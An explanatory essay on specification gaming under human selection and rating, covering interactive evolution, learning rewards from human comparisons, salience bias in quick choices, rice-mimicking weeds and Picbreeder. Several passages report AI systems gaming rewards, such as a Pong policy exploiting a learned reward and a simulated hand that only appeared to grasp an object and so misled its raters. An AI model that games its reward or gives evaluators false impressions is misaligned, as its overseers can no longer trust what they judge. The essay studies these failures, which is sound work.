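# When people select or rate outputs: attention, appearance and the exploitation of human judges

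## Replacing a written objective with a person's choice

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated measure of success without doing what the measure's designers intended. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the right answers and good marks but learns nothing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) introduce the problem with this comparison in *Specification gaming*, and by then they had collected around 60 cases from artificial systems.

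Usually the measure is a written objective, meaning a formula or program that scores outputs without a person judging them. A well-known failure dates from 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network driving its joints, and its score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, turning their height into speed. Some added a somersault and travelled further. The program had calculated speed correctly, but Sims wanted creatures that walked, so he had to let every body settle on the ground before the scoring began.

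Human choice looked like a way to avoid writing an objective, because people can often recognise what they cannot specify. Anyone watching the screen would have known at once that the creature was falling over. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Most people can tell a scrambled egg from a ruined one, but it is unclear how to write the difference as a function of the robot's sensor readings. People can sometimes demonstrate a task instead, but not easily when the body has many joints and a shape unlike their own. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players by 20 per cent on average without finishing the course.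 They thought that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented this.

A person can replace a written objective as a selector, who picks which outputs survive, are copied or are varied further, or as a rater, who scores or compares outputs so that a system can learn from the judgments. The procedures built around these roles emerged about a generation apart, and they put pressure on the person's judgment in different ways.

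### Breeding pictures by eye

An ordinary evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, each stored as a list of numbers or a piece of code. It scores them with a formula, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. Interactive evolution replaces the formula with a person, who chooses which designs to copy in each generation.

Much of the later work descends from a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show that small changes, selected again and again, can add up to large ones. Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, describes how it worked. Nine numbers, which he called genes, controlled a routine that drew a branching, tree-like figure, a "biomorph". The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, each with some gene slightly increased or decreased. The user clicked on one, which moved to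 the centre and produced fourteen offspring of its own, and the cycle began again. After enough generations the figures came to look like insects and flowers. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, points out that the computer generates every form blindly and the person only selects among them, so the drawings gradually come to reflect the user's taste.

Three years before the toppling creatures, Sims (1991) took the same loop much further in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*. In one program, 21 numbers determined how a three-dimensional plant branched and grew. To make an offspring, the computer copied each number from the parent, typically with a one-in-five chance of shifting it by a random amount. Another program evolved formulas that calculated a colour for every point of an image from the point's coordinates. A mutation could change a constant, exchange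 one function for another, or wrap the whole formula inside a new function, so the formulas could grow and the range of possible pictures had no fixed limit. The user could also mate two pictures to produce offspring that combined parts of both formulas.

Sims had a person do the selecting because he saw no good way to measure an image's visual success automatically. Genetic algorithms with a written objective commonly use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, but Sims showed the user 20 to 40 candidates at a time and bred from only one or two of them, partly because screen space is limited and partly because taste has no single best answer to search for. Acceptable plants took between 5 and 20 generations, and interesting images often took at least 10 to 40. A small part of the selection still followed a written criterion, because the computer discarded any formula that would take too long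 to draw before the user saw it.

By 2001, Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* could survey uses in music, industrial design, speech processing and the fitting of hearing aids. Fitting a hearing aid has a fairly definite aim, to help the wearer hear well, but much picture breeding has no aim of this kind. Sims observed that users either steer towards a goal they have in mind or follow whatever looks interesting. When users do the latter, it is not obvious what would count as gaming, because nobody has stated an intended outcome.

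### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the 1991 paper, Sims suggested saving people's choices and building a system that could generalise from them to what makes an image successful. He called this a difficult challenge. Christiano and colleagues did something similar 26 years later, for behaviour instead of pictures. They listed Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, among earlier work on optimising with human preferences.

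Their starting point was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Training a policy can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to sit and score. So Christiano and colleagues asked people for a small number of comparisons and fitted a reward model to them: a learned function that predicts human judgments and stands in for the rater during training. Training a system against such a model now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The 2017 version runs three processes at the same time:

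1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so as to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from recordings of this behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip or declares a tie. If the rater cannot compare them, the program drops the pair.
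3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

To use the rater's time well, the program trains several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and shows the rater the pairs on which the models' predictions disagree most. This method was crude, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects a rater's choice to a reward. Take two clips, A and B. Let R(A) be the reward that the model predicts for clip A, added up over every moment of the clip, and let R(B) be the same for clip B. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

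P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

In words, each clip has a weight that grows exponentially with its total reward, and the chance that the rater picks it is its share of the two weights combined. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A leads by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 3, it is 95 per cent. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make the following sum, taken over all the recorded comparisons, as small as possible:

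loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the rater chose A, and the values swap if the rater chose B. Both are one half for a tie. Confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss.

Raters also make mistakes, however large the difference between the clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps any predicted probability from rising above 95 per cent. This accounts for careless mistakes, but not for a rater who errs in the same direction every time. A consistent bias looks the same in the data as a preference, so the fitted reward includes it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, likewise gives the learning algorithm no information about the rater's systematic bias, and warns that this can lead to poor inferences about the rater's preferences.

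Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to score the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the policy trained on human judgments never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are confusing to watch. On one robotics task, human judgments worked better than simulated judgments computed from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked the raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

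A longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the instructions for raters. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. The same version reports that the researchers changed the rewards for the robotics tasks. The original rewards penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. This was reasonable for a fair test, but it meant the task had already been narrowed to what a viewer could judge.

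### The simulated backflip

The best-known demonstration used a task with no ready-made reward to hide. The researchers wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, and they acted as the raters themselves. After about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour at roughly four seconds per pair, Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the raters watched 45 minutes of footage, about one per cent of what the robot did.

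The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It came out as

reward = rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

where rotation is the speed of turning backwards, height is how high the robot's body is, drive adds up how hard each motor pushes in the direction its joint is already moving, and backslide is the speed of travel backwards. This function succeeded too, in that the robot did flip, but its authors judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. It is easy to see where the two hours went. Somebody had to think of drive and backslide as ingredients and then settle on the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, when a spectator asked to pick the better flip has no need of any of them.

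The backflip is limited evidence for human choice in general, because it is a single task and the team that built the method also judged the result's elegance. It was also an easy task for people to judge. A short video shows nearly everything that makes a backflip good, including whether the body goes all the way round and whether it lands on its foot. Raters who choose the clip that looks more like a backflip will therefore seldom choose the wrong one.

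### How much of the output a person sees

In interactive evolution, a picture has descendants only if a person has looked at it and chosen it. Even a long session of forty generations with forty pictures each produces only 1,600 pictures. A lapse of judgment has an immediate effect because a picture chosen for a bad reason becomes the parent of the whole next screen, but the person sees that screen and can choose differently.

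A rater's judgments reach the policy only through the reward model, which the training program queries far more often than it could query a person. In the Atari experiments, the reward model supplied the reward for all 50 million time steps of the policy's training. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips covered 275,000 steps, or about half of one per cent of that total. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, put the share of behaviour that a person has to review at around 0.1 per cent. The method is meant to save human effort, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that it reduces that effort by a factor of about 1,000. The drawback is that nearly all the reward that shapes the policy is the reward model's estimate of what a person would have preferred.

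The reward model's guesses can be wrong even if every human judgment behind them was right. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training on the game Pong, the policy later reached situations that no rater had judged, where the reward model could predict too much reward. In some runs, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues describe this as gaming the reward function. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons throughout training, so that raters could mark down such behaviour as it appeared. A learned reward can therefore fail because the person's judgments don't match the aim or because the model's predictions don't match the person's judgments, and fresh feedback corrects only the second problem.

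Either procedure can mislead people without a system that intends to fool anyone. In interactive evolution the variations are random, but if bright colour attracts clicks, the next screen will contain more of it, whether or not the user likes it on reflection. In learning from comparisons, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever earns a higher predicted reward. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight or intentions, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to the way people specify a task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The cuckoo chick, an example Dawkins uses for another purpose, is a parallel in nature. Its bright red beak and squawking influence the reed warbler that is raising it, though no cuckoo planned the effect. OpenAI's account of the backflip describes policies that "trick the evaluators", such as a simulated robot hand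 that only appeared to grasp an object, but the phrase may mean only that the evaluators got a false impression.

A person choosing which creatures to keep would probably have rejected Sims's toppling towers within a generation. But the person's choice is also a measure. Selection and training now favour whatever a person is likely to pick, and people pick by perceived quality, meaning how good an output seems to them, which may differ from how good it is. Does the person's choice close the gap between the measure and the aim, or move it from the wording of a formula to the person's judgment?

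## Why a hurried choice favours what stands out

People have to look at pictures or clips before they can compare them, and some draw the eye sooner than others. Salience is how strongly something draws attention, whatever its worth. It depends on contrast with the surroundings, so a dark packet stands out on a bright shelf. In laboratory experiments, mostly with snack food, salience affects what people take as well as where they look first, which means they aren't choosing purely by worth. The effect seems to be largest when they have only a glance.

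### Bright snacks and short glances

In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011) asked seven hungry people to rank 15 snacks by preference. Each person then made 1,050 choices between two of the snacks. The two appeared on a screen for 70, 100, 200, 300 or 500 milliseconds, each surrounded by eight other snacks. The researchers made one of the two stand out by dimming the rest of the screen to 65 per cent brightness. A pattern then covered everything, and the person looked towards the side where the snack they wanted had been. At the end, the researchers drew one trial at random and served the snack chosen in it, to give people a reason to choose honestly.

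The researchers checked each choice against the chooser's own earlier ranking of the snacks. At exposures shorter than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced the choice more than the ranking did. At longer exposures the ranking had more influence, though brightness still had a detectable effect at 500 milliseconds. When the two snacks were at least seven places apart in the ranking, people who had 300 milliseconds or more picked their preferred snack more than 70 per cent of the time, even when the other was brighter. When the snacks were closer in the ranking, people took the brighter but less-liked one at least 40 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that brightness had over 200 per cent more impact than one place in the ranking at the shortest exposures, and less impact than one place at the longest.

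Distraction made the effect last longer. In a second experiment, five people kept a running count while they chose, adding one whenever a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one whenever it turned red. Exposures now ranged from 100 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds, and liking clearly had more influence than brightness only at the longest exposure. When the same people answered by pressing a key instead of moving their eyes, liking became the stronger influence at one second. The researchers were surprised that the influence of brightness did not fall steadily with time in these experiments. They suggested afterwards that counting slowed the whole comparison, so brightness and liking both began to matter later.

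Samples of seven and five people are very small, even if each person made many choices. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (Dai, Cone and Moher, 2020) reports a larger test of the same design, with 50 people online. Each made 200 choices between a healthy and an unhealthy food whose taste they had rated one point apart on a five-point scale. They were asked to answer quickly but had no time limit. When neither food was brightened, people chose the healthy one half the time. Brightening the healthy food raised that share to 53 per cent, and brightening the unhealthy food lowered it to 47 per cent. Taste mattered far more, as people chose the healthy food 71 per cent of the time when they had rated it tastier and 29 per cent when they had rated it less tasty. In a second experiment, brightness also affected choices under a time limit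 and during a counting task.

The bias therefore appears in a larger sample, but it is small when people can look for as long as they like. The evidence that haste magnifies it is weaker, because the direct comparison of exposure times comes mainly from the small experiments by Milosavljevic and colleagues.

Researchers have also steered attention without changing brightness, for instance by showing one option for longer than the other. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments of this sort, in which people would choose each option half the time if the manipulation had no effect. People chose the option they had seen for longer 54.1 per cent of the time, and the option the experimenter had made them look at last 53.2 per cent of the time. Controlling where they looked first made no reliable difference. Such experiments are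 better evidence than records of where people look of their own accord, because people also look at an option they have already settled on.

A shift of three or four percentage points hardly matters to somebody buying one snack, but it matters more in a procedure that breeds from every choice. Suppose that half of a large population of pictures is bright, that brightness has nothing to do with quality, and that each place in the next generation goes to a copy of the winner of a random pair. If a bright picture beats a dull one 53 times in 100, bright pictures will make up about 77 per cent of the population after 20 generations and about 92 per cent after 40. Sims reported runs of similar length for his evolved images, with 40 generations falling within his range. A real session of interactive evolution has far fewer pictures, however, so chance would play a larger part.

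It is harder to say how hurried selectors and raters are. Somebody who scans a screen of 30 pictures in ten seconds gives each a third of a second, well within the range of the snack experiments. The researchers who taught the simulated robot to do a backflip took much longer, about four seconds over each pair of clips, but a moving robot also takes longer to make out than a chocolate bar.

### How salience gets into the choice

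One way salience can affect a choice is by influencing where people look. Towal, Mormann and Koch (2013), in *Simultaneous modeling of visual saliency and value computation improves predictions of economic choice*, had people pick one food from a crowded display and compared four models of where they looked. One model used only salience, one used only value, and the other two combined them by adding or multiplying. Models that gave salience one-third of the weight and value two-thirds did significantly better than models that used only one of them. In their full account, only value directly drives the final decision, but salience affects it indirectly by influencing where people look. Mormann and Koch had also worked on the snack experiment, and both were advisers to the company whose software calculated the salience of each item.

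Chen, Mihalas and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms underlying the influence of saliency on value-based decisions*, tested the question independently, using coloured targets instead of food. Nine people chose between targets whose colours were each worth a fixed number of points, from 0 to 80, and had up to two seconds to answer. All the targets were equally easy to find, but some colours were vivid and others were pale. People made the most mistakes when the less valuable target was the more vivid. The researchers then fitted models in which evidence for each option builds up over time and the options inhibit each other. The full pattern of reaction times matched a model in which evidence for a vivid target starts to build up earlier, not one in which it builds up faster. A fixed head start has less effect on a longer decision, which would explain why salience matters less as people take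 more time.

The bias also affects memory tasks that have a right answer. In *The effect of visual salience on memory-based choices*, people had to find the item that matched one they had seen before. They tended to choose a salient item, although salience had no bearing on the task. When they had to find an item that did not match, they chose the salient one less often. People therefore seem to have taken the salient item for the match, because if salience had only attracted responses, they would have chosen that item more often in both tasks.

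Relying on salience in a hurry can be sensible. In *Optimal reward harvesting in complex perceptual environments*, Navalpakkam, Koch, Rangel and Perona (2010) had people try to earn as much money as they could by choosing quickly from a brief display. A Caltech news item by Ticehurst, *Christof Koch and Pietro Perona found that human decisions are influenced by both value and saliency*, reports that people combined value and salience in a way consistent with an ideal Bayesian observer, one that makes the best possible use of uncertain evidence. After a very short look, people know most about the items they saw clearly, so choosing one of those can be a good bet. It is a worse bet if the items are descendants of earlier winners, because those winners may have been chosen for standing out.

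### A model of a single choice

A simple model shows how much quality such a judge gives up. It is an illustration and does not come from a fit to any of these experiments. The idea of a weight on salience has a precedent in economics, where Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, set out a theory of shoppers who give too much weight to whichever attribute of a product, such as its quality or its price, stands out against the other goods on offer. Here, let each candidate's perceived quality be

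P = Q + wS + E

where Q is how good the candidate is, S is its salience, w is the weight that the judge's attention gives to salience, and E is random error in the judge's impression. Measure Q and S so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates. Let E have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σE, and let all three be independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation of perceived quality is then

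σP = √(1 + w² + σE²)

The judge picks the candidate with the highest P out of n. Let i be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 15 candidates, the number of figures on Dawkins's biomorph screen, i is about 1.74. The winner's perceived quality will on average be i × σP above the mean, but only part of this is real quality. For every unit by which a candidate's P exceeds the mean, its Q is on average 1/σP² above the mean and its S is w/σP² above it. Multiplying by i × σP gives

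gain in quality = i / σP

gain in salience = i × w / σP

A judge who saw quality perfectly would gain the full 1.74 standard deviations of quality, and one who picked blindly would gain nothing. Other judges fall in between:

| Judge, choosing from 15 candidates | w | σE | Gain in quality | Gain in salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| Careful about salience, but with more random error | 0.5 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
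| Hurried | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| Hurried, with the random error removed | 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.55 |

The hurried judge gets half as much quality as the careful one and twice as much salience. Most of the loss in quality comes from the greater weight on salience. More random error alone would lower the careful judge's gain in quality only from 1.42 to 1.16, and removing all random error from the hurried judge would raise that judge's gain only from 0.71 to 0.78. This limits averaging as a remedy, because averaging many people's opinions reduces random error but leaves any weight they all share. Giving the judge 40 candidates raises i to 2.16 and increases both gains, but the gain in salience is still w times the gain in quality.

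So far the judge has always ended up with something better than average. This can fail if quality and salience are correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the gain in quality becomes

gain in quality = i × (1 + wρ) / σP, with σP = √(1 + w² + 2wρ + σE²)

When the correlation ρ is below −1/w, the gain is negative, meaning that choosing the best-looking candidate gives a worse result on average than choosing at random. The threshold is −0.5 for the hurried judge and −2 for the careful judge, which no correlation can reach. With a correlation of −0.7, the careful judge still gains 1.26 in quality while the hurried judge loses 0.39. A negative correlation could arise where the features that make a candidate stand out also reduce its quality, as when a garish background hides the detail of a picture. Haste does much less harm when the correlation is positive. At +0.5, the hurried judge gains 1.23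 in quality and the careful judge gains 1.53, so relying on what stands out makes sense in such cases.

The model covers a single choice and leaves out inheritance, so it cannot predict how much of the winner's quality or salience its offspring will inherit. It treats salience as a fixed property of each candidate, although a bright picture no longer stands out once the whole screen is bright. It keeps w constant, although tiredness and novelty can change a person's attention during a session. It assumes that quality exists apart from the judge's impression, which is doubtful when somebody breeds pictures with no aim. The values of w and σE are invented. In the snack experiments, salience outweighed liking when glances were very short, or somewhat longer if people were also counting. These experiments provide no evidence for a weight of 2 when someone judges at leisure.

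### Weeds that came to look like rice

Farmers were selecting plants by eye, including weeds, long before anyone bred pictures on a screen. Barnyard grass is among the worst weeds of rice fields. Its common form sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but a form that grows in Asian paddies stands upright and has green stems, like rice. Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry. *Hiding in plain sight* (2019), an account from Washington University in St. Louis of a genetic study of the weed, attributes the resemblance to hand weeding. Asian farmers traditionally planted and weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stuck out. Plants that looked a little more like rice survived more often and left more seed, so the likeness improved over hundreds of generations.

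According to the *Revised Barnyardgrass Factsheet* (2025) from GROW, a weed-management network, some farmers spread the weed themselves, often by mistaking its seedlings for rice and transplanting them into the paddies, where the plants escaped later weeding. These farmers selected the plants in both senses, by sparing them and by propagating them.

Whether a picture on a selector's screen or a weed in a paddy survives depends on the impression it leaves in a quick look, though standing out helps the picture and harms the weed. If quality means being a useful crop, the paddy is a more extreme case than any in the table above, because barnyard grass could not turn into rice and selection by eye could improve only its appearance.

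The evidence that hand weeding produced the mimic is indirect and comes from genomes, dates and geography. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, one of the researchers recounts how they tested which plants resembled rice. They grew more than 800 samples of barnyard grass from China in an experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the work in 2018 with a core set of about 250. They then compared the genomes of mimics and non-mimics and found that the mimics descend from ordinary barnyard grass and split from it as recently as 1,000 years ago. They also found signs of selection in regions containing genes for plant shape, including one that controls the angle at which side shoots grow. The date of the split falls in the Song dynasty, when China's economic centre was moving to the Yangtze basin, the population was growing fast and a quick-maturing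 rice from Southeast Asia allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may well have weeded more intensively under these conditions, though this is conjecture.

Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the form that mimics rice has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because machines do the planting and weeding there, so looking like rice brings little advantage. This is a rough comparison, since the valley also differs in other ways from regions where people weed by hand, and a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

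Selection by appearance needs little to produce a lookalike. In the paddy, mutation produced varied weeds and farmers chose which to pull, but nothing in the process modelled what farmers notice. Training on human comparisons adds a model of what human judges notice. What selection favoured in the field also changed with the method of weeding. Herbicides kill weeds whatever they look like, and where farmers rely on them, barnyard grass and its relatives have evolved resistance to several.

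## Picbreeder: selecting what is interesting, with no target

Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, opened to the public in August 2007. Visitors chose whatever pictures they liked, and nobody had decided beforehand what the site should produce. A weed that passes for rice is plainly a failure of selection by eye, because the farmer is trying to protect a crop, but Picbreeder had no comparable target. Its results include some of the best evidence that human choice can guide a search well. They also raise the question of whether specification gaming is possible when the only aim is to please the person who chooses.

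### How the site worked

A small neural network draws each picture. For each point, it takes the horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returns a hue, saturation and brightness. Its nodes compute these using simple functions, such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetrical. These networks, called compositional pattern-producing networks, therefore tend to produce repetition and symmetry before anyone selects a picture.

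The breeding resembles that of Dawkins's biomorphs. In *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), the user sees a screen of 15 pictures and selects one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT mates and mutates the parents' networks to fill the next screen. NEAT starts from very small networks and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more intricate as a lineage gets older. Users can publish a picture they like on the site with a few descriptive tags.

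Anyone could then branch from a published picture by copying its network and breeding from the copy, while the original stayed on the site. One person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, and branching let the next person start where the last one had stopped. With branching, users also didn't have to agree with each other. The Living Image Project, an earlier site built on similar networks, pooled its visitors' votes and needed 300 for each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 generations.

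By August 2010, Picbreeder held over 7,500 published pictures, the product of over 155,000 selections. The researchers had bred 827 of these themselves. The average published picture took about 20 generations in its final session, and about 151 counting its ancestors' sessions. That total can be much higher than the average of about 21 selections per picture because many pictures share ancestors. Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, give a later count of almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

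Picbreeder users bred recognisable faces, animals, landscapes and planets. For comparison, Secretan and colleagues evolved the same kind of image-generating networks with random selections, for similar numbers of generations. These pictures had more structure than random dots but did not look like anything familiar. The comparison is informal, since the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, but it suggests that the networks' built-in symmetry was not enough to produce a face or a fish and that people's choices were needed.

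### Six pictures as targets

A more demanding comparison puts a written objective in the person's place. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and tried to evolve them again with the same algorithm and the same kind of network. This time a formula did the selecting, by scoring each candidate on its resemblance to the target. It compared the brightness at each point of a 128-by-128 grid, and also the change in brightness between neighbouring points. Where a feature had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference between them counted as

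d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

This is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the two values move apart. If E is the average of d over all the features, the candidate's score was

fitness = 1 − E²

A run succeeded if it produced a score above 0.75, which requires E below 0.5. Woolley and Stanley made 20 runs for each target. Each run could last up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

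| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

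The formula recovered three of the six images, one of them only once. The Skull's lineage on Picbreeder had 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 in all. Each of the 20 failed attempts to find it again went through about 4.5 million pictures.

To check whether the formula measured resemblance poorly, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network layout for the Simple image. This left only five connection weights to adjust, and 19 of 20 runs then succeeded. But their main argument is that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have done worse. For about seven generations, the ancestors of the Eye looked nothing like an eye. The ancestors of the Skull included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. These were stepping stones, meaning intermediate results that make a later one reachable without resembling it. Picbreeder's users kept the dish because they liked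 it as it was, whereas a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull discards it, and a more accurate formula discards it more reliably.

*Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, a set of course slides, gives another example, the discovery of a car on Picbreeder. A user was breeding variations on an alien's face when the eyes moved down the picture and began to look like wheels, so they decided to breed cars instead. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general argument that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for deciding which direction to search.

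Most of these runs scored badly, which is a different fault from specification gaming, where a run scores well without doing what the designer wanted, as Sims's toppling creatures did. The successful runs come closer to gaming, because they produced acceptable copies of the Crescent but used networks with nearly four times as many connections as the original. Woolley and Stanley explain that the formula rewards any small change that improves part of the picture, so the search builds the picture in pieces, and each piece needs its own part of the network.

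The experiment does not show that people are better than a formula at reaching a target. The 74 generations count only the line that led to the Skull, not the lines that led elsewhere, and nobody on that line was looking for a skull. Woolley and Stanley say it would be virtually impossible for a person to breed the same skull again from scratch, and that users who arrive with a fixed aim often find the site frustrating. They would rather judge a search by whether it keeps finding interesting things than by whether it can find one of them again. That is reasonable for a site meant for exploration, but it means that users' interest both guides the search and determines whether it has succeeded.

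### Two identical skulls

The oversized networks suggested that how a picture is found affects the network that draws it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely with the Skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They first rearranged the Skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. This network learned to draw a skull that looks the same as the original.

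Every node in such a network responds to every point of the picture, so Kumar and colleagues could display each node's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate nodes correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the nodes' pictures are a patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output. The researchers then varied the weights one at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed an eye but still produced a skull, while changing a weight in the copy only distorted the picture. They call the copy an "imposter", and they report the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple from the site.

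Users normally chose by looking at pictures, not networks, yet their choices led to such orderly networks. One likely reason is that they saw each network's offspring. If small mutations turn a skull into a mess, the next screen is full of messes and the user will probably go back or give up. If the mutations open a mouth or narrow an eye, the user has something worth choosing. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) similarly suggests that Picbreeder favours networks whose small changes give varied and meaningful pictures. Repeated selection can therefore test how a network responds to mutation, which no single picture reveals. Users' taste for attractive pictures also seems to have improved the networks. Kumar and colleagues say that people find symmetry beautiful and tend to pick it early, and that later pictures then inherit it.

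Lehman and Stanley also tested whether the internal order has any practical use. They repeatedly retrained networks on one region of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest. In all four such tasks, the Picbreeder networks preserved the rest of the picture better than trained copies did. Both kinds of network did badly when the new target was a skull with an X painted across one side, because the internal order helps only with changes that fit it and the X was arbitrary.

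It is less clear how much of this order is due to people. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its weights and retrained it by gradient descent. The retrained network regained some of the order, including a good deal of symmetry, but this was fragile and never matched the original. They also cut a large trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing nodes that duplicated others, and again found more order in what was left. Other ways of cutting a network to the same size did not have this effect, and the network's depth also mattered. Part of the difference therefore lies in the wiring, but NEAT and the users produced the wiring together, so their contributions are hard to separate.

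Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, go further and do without human selection. They train a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and they penalise the first network when its activity is hard to compress. The first network then draws the butterfly with much more regular internal patterns than ordinary training gives. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that this kind of order might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but Sheppard and colleagues conclude that it may not. Stanley and Joel Lehman co-wrote both papers, so they are revising their own earlier suggestion. The whole comparison rests on a handful of Picbreeder's successful pictures, so it shows that choosing by eye can go along with good hidden structure, but not that it usually does.

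### What users rewarded

The site's records of ratings, tags and branching show more directly what people favoured. None of them measures how eye-catching an image is, so any tendency to favour eye-catching images has to be inferred.

Users could rate each other's pictures, and a picture's average rating had almost nothing to do with how long it had been evolving. The correlation between rating and total number of generations was 0.088, which accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in ratings. Ratings were also only weakly correlated with the number of nodes (0.12) and connections (0.11) in a picture's network. This is much the same finding, because older lineages nearly always had larger networks.

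The weak correlations between complexity and ratings may be partly due to noise, so they don't establish that simple, striking pictures pleased people as much as intricate ones. The average picture had only 1.37 ratings, so its "average" was often one person's opinion, and this kind of noise pushes any correlation towards zero. There is also no reason why a picture should improve merely because its network grows. Secretan and colleagues draw a comparison with the *Mona Lisa*, which people still admire as much as later art or more. The weak correlations are a reason not to treat complexity as a sign of quality, but they are not evidence that users were misled by bright colours.

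The tags are probably the best evidence in the records that users favoured eye-catching images. "Face" and "Eye" are the two most common tags, followed by "Alien", "Creature", "Fish" and "Bird". People readily see faces where there are none. Dorin (2013), in *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art*, gives the example of a river stone shaped like a face, which an early relative of humans collected about three million years ago. Similarly, a user scanning 15 blobs is more likely to pick one with two dark spots than one without.

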